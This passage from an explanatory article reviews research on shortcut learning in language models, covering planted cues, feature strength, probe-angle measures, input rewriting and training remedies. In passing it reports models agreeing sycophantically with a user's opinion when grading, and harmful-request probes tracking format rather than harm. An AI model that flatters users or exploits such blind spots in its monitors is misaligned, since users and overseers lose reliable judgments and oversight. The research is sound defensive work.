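where *z* was the result of a longer calculation. During training, a program chose *y* so that the total always equalled *z*. If *z* is 3, then (3²)² is 81, which becomes 1, and *y* has to be 2. A model that can see the working could skip the last steps and copy the 3. For the test, the program chose *y* independently. If *z* is 3 and *y* is 5, the right answer is 6, and a model that copies *z* will answer 3.

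The table gives the results on 300 test expressions for each cue.

| Planted cue | Full working: accuracy | Full working: shortcut rate | Separate contexts: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| An earlier result, as above | 7.0% | 92.7% | 87.3% |
| A number used in a hidden step | 0.3% | 99.3% | 86.0% |
| Sum of the first three results in the working | 10.3% | 88.0% | 95.7% |
| Sum of the last three results | 1.0% | 79.7% | 99.7% |
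| Sum of the positions where a result is 0 | 14.7% | 69.7% | 97.0% |
| Whether the answer's position in the text is even or odd | 9.7% | 90.3% | 99.7% |

On ordinary test items, where the cue still worked, the model with the full working scored at least 99.7% in all six experiments. Random digits would match the cue only about 10% of the time, so the shortcut rates in the first five rows are strong evidence that the model had learned the planted rule. But that rule doesn't fully explain the fourth row, where at least 19% of the answers matched neither the cue nor the correct result. There, the model had either learned a different rule or applied the planted one badly.

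In the last row, the shortcut rate gives no information beyond the accuracy. That task has only two possible answers, and the test contained only items where the cue was wrong, so every mistake counts as following the cue. The shortcut rate is informative only when a task has more than one possible wrong answer.

The model with separate contexts did well because it could not see the cue. Yang and colleagues excluded versions in which the text it could see still revealed the hidden number, since the model could then learn the same shortcut. So hiding irrelevant text is effective when a developer knows which text is irrelevant. That text is easy to identify in arithmetic, but in a customer's message the same words often serve as both the cue and the request.

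### Feature strength

An experiment from August 2026 tested which of two features a classifier learns when they always occur together in training. Every training text in one class was computer code with Spanish wording, and every text in the other was English prose, so the classifier could separate them by language or by whether they contained code. When the researchers gave it the two missing combinations, Spanish prose and code with English wording, it classified them by language.

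The researchers repeated this with 37 features, such as formal style, capital letters, medical topics and lying. For a pair of features *A* and *B*, they measured how strongly the classifier sided with *A* on the two missing combinations, as average log-odds (the natural logarithm of the odds). They call this *D*(*A*, *B*) and found that they could approximate it by giving each feature a single number, its strength *s*:

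*D*(*A*, *B*) ≈ *s*(*A*) − *s*(*B*).

These strengths work like chess ratings, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts the result of their game. If language had a strength of 8 and code a strength of 3, the classifier would follow language with log-odds of 5, or odds of about 150 to 1. Strengths calculated from all the other pairs predicted which of the two the classifier would follow in a new pair 92.4% of the time when the researchers trained the whole model, Qwen3-1.7B, and 96.5% of the time when they trained only a probe.

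The strongest features included the language of the text and "leetspeak", which replaces letters with digits, both of which affect almost every word. Lying, harmful advice and sycophancy were among the weakest. In one comparison, the training texts were either emotional and false or unemotional and true. The trained model then received an unemotional passage in which every sentence was false, including a claim that clockwork engines under the Atlantic cause the tides. It classed the passage with the unemotional, true texts, with odds of about 270 to 1.

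For probes, a short calculation explains why the stronger feature wins. Suppose feature *A* moves the average hidden state by a vector *a* in one direction or the other, and feature *B* moves it by *b*. The two training classes then have the averages *a* + *b* and −*a* − *b*, and a simple probe points from one to the other, in the direction *a* + *b*. A text with the first value of *A* but the second value of *B* has the average *a* − *b*. Its score is

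(*a* + *b*) · (*a* − *b*) = |*a*|² − |*b*|².

The probe therefore tracks whichever feature changes the hidden states more, even if it was meant to track the other. This is only approximately true of real probes, but it suggests why a probe meant to detect harmful requests might detect their format instead. Changing the format can alter the hidden states at every token, while the harm may lie in a single word.

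When the whole model was trained, naming the intended feature in the prompt usually moved the model towards that feature, but it hardly changed probes. Harmful advice was also a stronger feature in a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B.

A single number per feature doesn't capture everything that affects what a model learns. The model learned mood when confident texts were always happy and hedged texts always sad, but it learned confidence when the researchers reversed the pairing. Results were also unstable when features had similar strength, and about 40% of those training runs produced a model that gave nearly every text the same label. AI agents wrote much of the project's code. The researchers think at least one of their conclusions is probably wrong, but they see about an 80% chance that their overall picture is right.

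### The angle between two probes

The first two measures require a test in which the cue is wrong. Singh (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, proposed one that looks at the hidden states instead. It uses two probes, one trained to detect the concept (for example, whether a review is positive) and one trained to detect the cue (for example, whether it is in capitals). Each probe has a list of weights, *w*₁ and *w*₂, which points in some direction. Singh's measure, called CDRE, is the absolute value of the cosine of the angle between them:

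CDRE = |*w*₁ · *w*₂| / (‖*w*₁‖ ‖*w*₂‖).

CDRE is easy to calculate by hand when each probe has only two weights. If the concept probe is (3, 4) and the cue probe is (4, 3), their dot product is 3 × 4 + 4 × 3 = 24. Each vector has length 5, so CDRE is 24/(5 × 5) = 0.96, and the two probes respond to nearly the same thing. If the cue probe is (4, −3) instead, the dot product is 12 − 12 = 0, so CDRE is also 0. Singh hypothesizes that a shortcut does the most harm when CDRE is high in the later layers.

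Singh trained Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B with three cues. For the first two, the task was to label sentences as positive or negative. One cue was capitalization, with negative sentences in capitals and positive ones in lower case. The other was a speaker label, with "Speaker 1:" before positive sentences and "Speaker 2:" before negative ones. The third cue was word overlap in MultiNLI, the natural shortcut that HANS was built to expose. The table shows the results when the cue matched the label in 99% of the training examples. The gap is accuracy on items where the cue always works minus accuracy on items where it doesn't help.

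| Cue | Gap, Llama | Gap, Gemma | CDRE in later layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 51 points | 39 points | about 0.3 |
| Speaker prefix | 30 points | 15 points | about 0.1 |
| Word overlap | 15 points | 14 points | about 0.1 |

Capitals had the highest CDRE and lowered accuracy the most. Llama's accuracy on sentences without the cue fell from 93.2% to 49.0%, which is no better than guessing. Singh treats the speaker prefix as the harmless case because probes could detect it almost perfectly but CDRE stayed low. Gemma's smaller gap gives this some support, but Llama's results do not, because the prefix lowered Llama's accuracy by twice as much as word overlap did, at about the same CDRE.

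A measure of this kind can miss a shortcut. Take the two probes with a CDRE of zero, (3, 4) and (4, −3), and suppose that the model's final decision uses their sum, (7, 1). The dot product of this sum with the first probe is 21 + 4 = 25, and with the second it is 28 − 3 = 25. The decision therefore depends equally on the concept and the cue, although their directions are at right angles. A high CDRE may be a useful warning, but a low one does not rule out a shortcut. To find out how much a cue matters, one would also have to compare its direction with the one the model uses to decide.

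### Rewriting the input and averaging

Once researchers know the cue, they can try to remove its influence without retraining the model. Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, do this by rewriting the input. An editor, which can be another language model, produces one version of the text for each value of the cue and leaves the rest unchanged. The original model judges every version, and the final prediction is a weighted average:

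*f*(*x*) = Σ *w*ₛ *M*(*x*ₛ),

where *x*ₛ is the version with cue value *s*, *M* is the model's probability for that version, and the weights *w*ₛ add up to 1.

In an invented example, a model judges from a short biography whether someone is a paralegal or an attorney, and it relies partly on gender. It gives a probability of 0.9 for paralegal if the text is about a woman and 0.5 if the same text is about a man. Averaging the two probabilities with equal weights gives a prediction of (0.9 + 0.5)/2 = 0.7, whether the original biography was about a woman or a man.

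Matton and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, the best possible prediction that ignores the cue is an average of this kind. Each version is weighted by how often its cue value appears among training texts with the same relevant content. In the example, one would need to know what share of the people with such a career in the training data were women.

Nobody can work out this share from the trained model's answers about the two biographies. If women made up 75% of the paralegals and 25% of the attorneys in the training data, a model that had learned the data perfectly could give the answers 0.9 and 0.5, and the best prediction would be 0.75. If those percentages were 90% and 50%, the model could give the same two answers, but the best prediction would be 0.83.

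Equal weights avoid the problem. Under the same assumptions, they rank all the texts correctly from least to most likely to be about a paralegal, so the AUC is as high as it can be. Only the probabilities are slightly off, such as 0.7 instead of 0.75 or 0.83. Matton and colleagues also tried to estimate the weights from the probability the model assigns to each version's text. This requires the model to have learned the distribution of the training texts as well as their labels. A third variant runs three checks on unlabelled data and uses the estimated weights only if all three succeed.

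They tested the method on six models with 1.5 to 12 billion parameters. One task was to choose between attorney and paralegal. The other was to grade solutions to mathematics problems, where the cue was an added opinion, such as "I think this solution is incorrect". In training, this sentence accompanied 95% of the incorrect solutions and 5% of the correct ones. In the test, these shares were reversed. The table gives the average AUC for models trained to predict the full text and for models trained to predict only the answer.

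| Method | Grading, full text | Occupation, full text | Grading, answer only | Occupation, answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rewriting | 0.062 | 0.271 | 0.077 | 0.378 |
| Equal weights | 0.700 | 0.913 | 0.676 | 0.945 |
| Estimated weights | 0.745 | 0.930 | 0.654 | 0.814 |
| Choice by the three checks | 0.725 | 0.930 | 0.676 | 0.945 |
| Retraining on balanced data | 0.688 | 0.938 | 0.791 | 0.945 |

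Without rewriting, the models almost always rated an incorrect solution above a correct one, because they relied on the opinion. Averaging removed most of this effect. As expected, the estimated weights did better when the model had learned to predict the full text. They also beat equal weights at grading. That should be impossible if the theorem's assumptions hold exactly, so the assumptions are only approximately true here.

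The method also helped models that had not been trained on the planted cue. Their AUC for grading was 0.113 because they tended to agree with the user, and equal weights raised it to 0.609. Deleting the opinion did about as well, at 0.619, but gave less accurate probabilities. An AUC of about 0.6 is still poor, since removing the cue does not teach a model to grade mathematics.

Both tasks suited the method because their texts were easy to edit. In the grading task, a program only had to replace one sentence. Claude Opus edited the biographies, and the only paralegals in the test set were those whose biographies it could rewrite for both genders and without any gender, which left out the hardest texts to edit. For a greeting detector that responds to "hello", an editor would have to remove the word from "Hello, my program won't compile" and still leave a greeting, and add it to a complaint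 without making the complaint a greeting. The theorem assumes that such edits are possible.

### Changing the training

A developer who controls the training can try to stop the model from learning the shortcut. Singh added a penalty to the loss that grows when the concept and the cue point in similar directions in the last layer. During training, the program regularly refits the two probes on a balanced set of examples, in which the cue gives no information about the label. The table gives accuracy on items where the cue doesn't help. The last column shows results for Just Train Twice, an existing method that trains a model, finds its errors and trains again with more weight on them.

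| Cue | Model | Ordinary training | With the penalty | Just Train Twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals | Llama | 69.6% | 79.6% | 67.9% |
| Capitals | Gemma | 61.2% | 71.2% | 62.7% |
| Speaker prefix | Llama | 86.0% | 85.8% | 88.1% |
| Speaker prefix | Gemma | 88.2% | 88.0% | 88.9% |
| Word overlap | Llama | 80.2% | 90.2% | 81.6% |
| Word overlap | Gemma | 81.3% | 91.3% | 81.6% |

The figures for ordinary training differ from those in the earlier experiment partly because Singh used 10,000 training examples here instead of 2,000 for the first two cues. When the cue was capitals, Just Train Twice had few errors to use, because the shortcut worked so well that Llama got only seven of the 10,000 training examples wrong.

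The penalty seems to help with capitals and word overlap. It did not help with the speaker prefix, which still left Llama with a gap of 14 points. The reported gain for capitals and word overlap is exactly 10.0 points in all four cases, and the loss with the speaker prefix is exactly 0.2 points for both models. Separate training runs rarely agree so closely, so someone should repeat the experiment before relying on these figures.

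Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models*, do not tell the program what the cue is. Their method uses gradients, the lists of numbers that say how each training example would change the model. It compares every example's gradient with the average gradient on a small validation set in which only the true rule works. An example that would push the model in a different direction is suspect. So is one whose gradient comes mostly from the final answer and hardly at all from the steps that lead to it. If *A* is the cosine between the two gradients and *R* is the share that comes from the answer, then with the settings they chose, the example's score and weight are

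*S* = max(0, 0.3 − *A*) + max(0, *R* − 0.5), weight = e^(−3*S*).

An example with *A* = −0.1 and *R* = 0.5 has a score of 0.4, so it counts only about 30% as much as an unsuspicious one. A second step, called gradient surgery, removes the component of a suspect example's gradient that directly opposes the validation gradient. But the formula applies whenever *A* is below 0.3, so it also removes the useful component from examples that agree only slightly with the validation set.

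Cao and colleagues tested this on a model with 3.2 million parameters and three artificial tasks. In one, the model had to say whether *a* + *b* is at least 10, and the shortcut was to check only whether *a* is at least 5. On test items where the shortcut gives the wrong answer, average accuracy over the three tasks was 19.4% with ordinary training and 87.9% with their method. The best of the other methods reached 54.6%. Using only example weighting or only gradient surgery gave about 40%. A separate comparison lists 74.2% for the same settings as the 87.9% result, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

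Unlike in the other experiments, 70% of the answers in the training data followed the shortcut and 30% followed the true rule, so most of the training answers are wrong when the two disagree, as for 6 + 1. The shortcut fits the data better than the true rule, so a model that learns it is not choosing the easier of two equally good rules. Only the 500 validation examples show that the true rule is the intended one. If *a* and *b* are single digits, there are only 100 possible sums, and the validation examples would cover nearly all of them. Cao and colleagues should have compared their method with a model trained directly on the validation set.

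The August 2026 experiment on feature strength included a simpler remedy. The researchers added one of the two missing combinations to the training data, labelled by the intended feature, and tested the classifier on the other. In the example with Spanish code and English prose, they could add Spanish prose labelled as prose and test on English code. This worked in 69% of the pairs. It failed mainly when the unintended feature was much stronger, and especially when the intended one was a behavior such as lying. When they added only a few counterexamples instead, the effect depended on their number, not their share of the data.

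### What a developer has to know in advance

| Method | What it requires about the shortcut | What else it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting and averaging | The cue and all its values | A reliable editor, and several model calls per input |
| Penalty on aligned probes | The cue, marked on a balanced set of examples | Labels and control of the training |
| Weighting by gradients | Nothing | Examples where only the true rule works, and control of the training |
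| Counterexamples | Enough to find or write examples where the cue is wrong | Correct labels and control of the training |

Rewriting is the only one of these methods that works on a finished model. With equal weights, it needs no labels and no access to the model beyond the probabilities of its answers. But the developer has to specify exactly what to change. Rewriting can remove a shortcut the developer suspects, such as the word "honestly", but it won't remove one they haven't noticed, such as excited customers' tendency to name their country.

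Weighting by gradients doesn't require anyone to name the cue, but it does require a validation set in which the shortcut fails. If the validation examples come from the same source as the training data, the two gradients will agree, and the method will give full weight to the examples that teach the shortcut. To build a suitable validation set, someone usually has to suspect what the shortcut is, or collect data from a source that happens not to share it.
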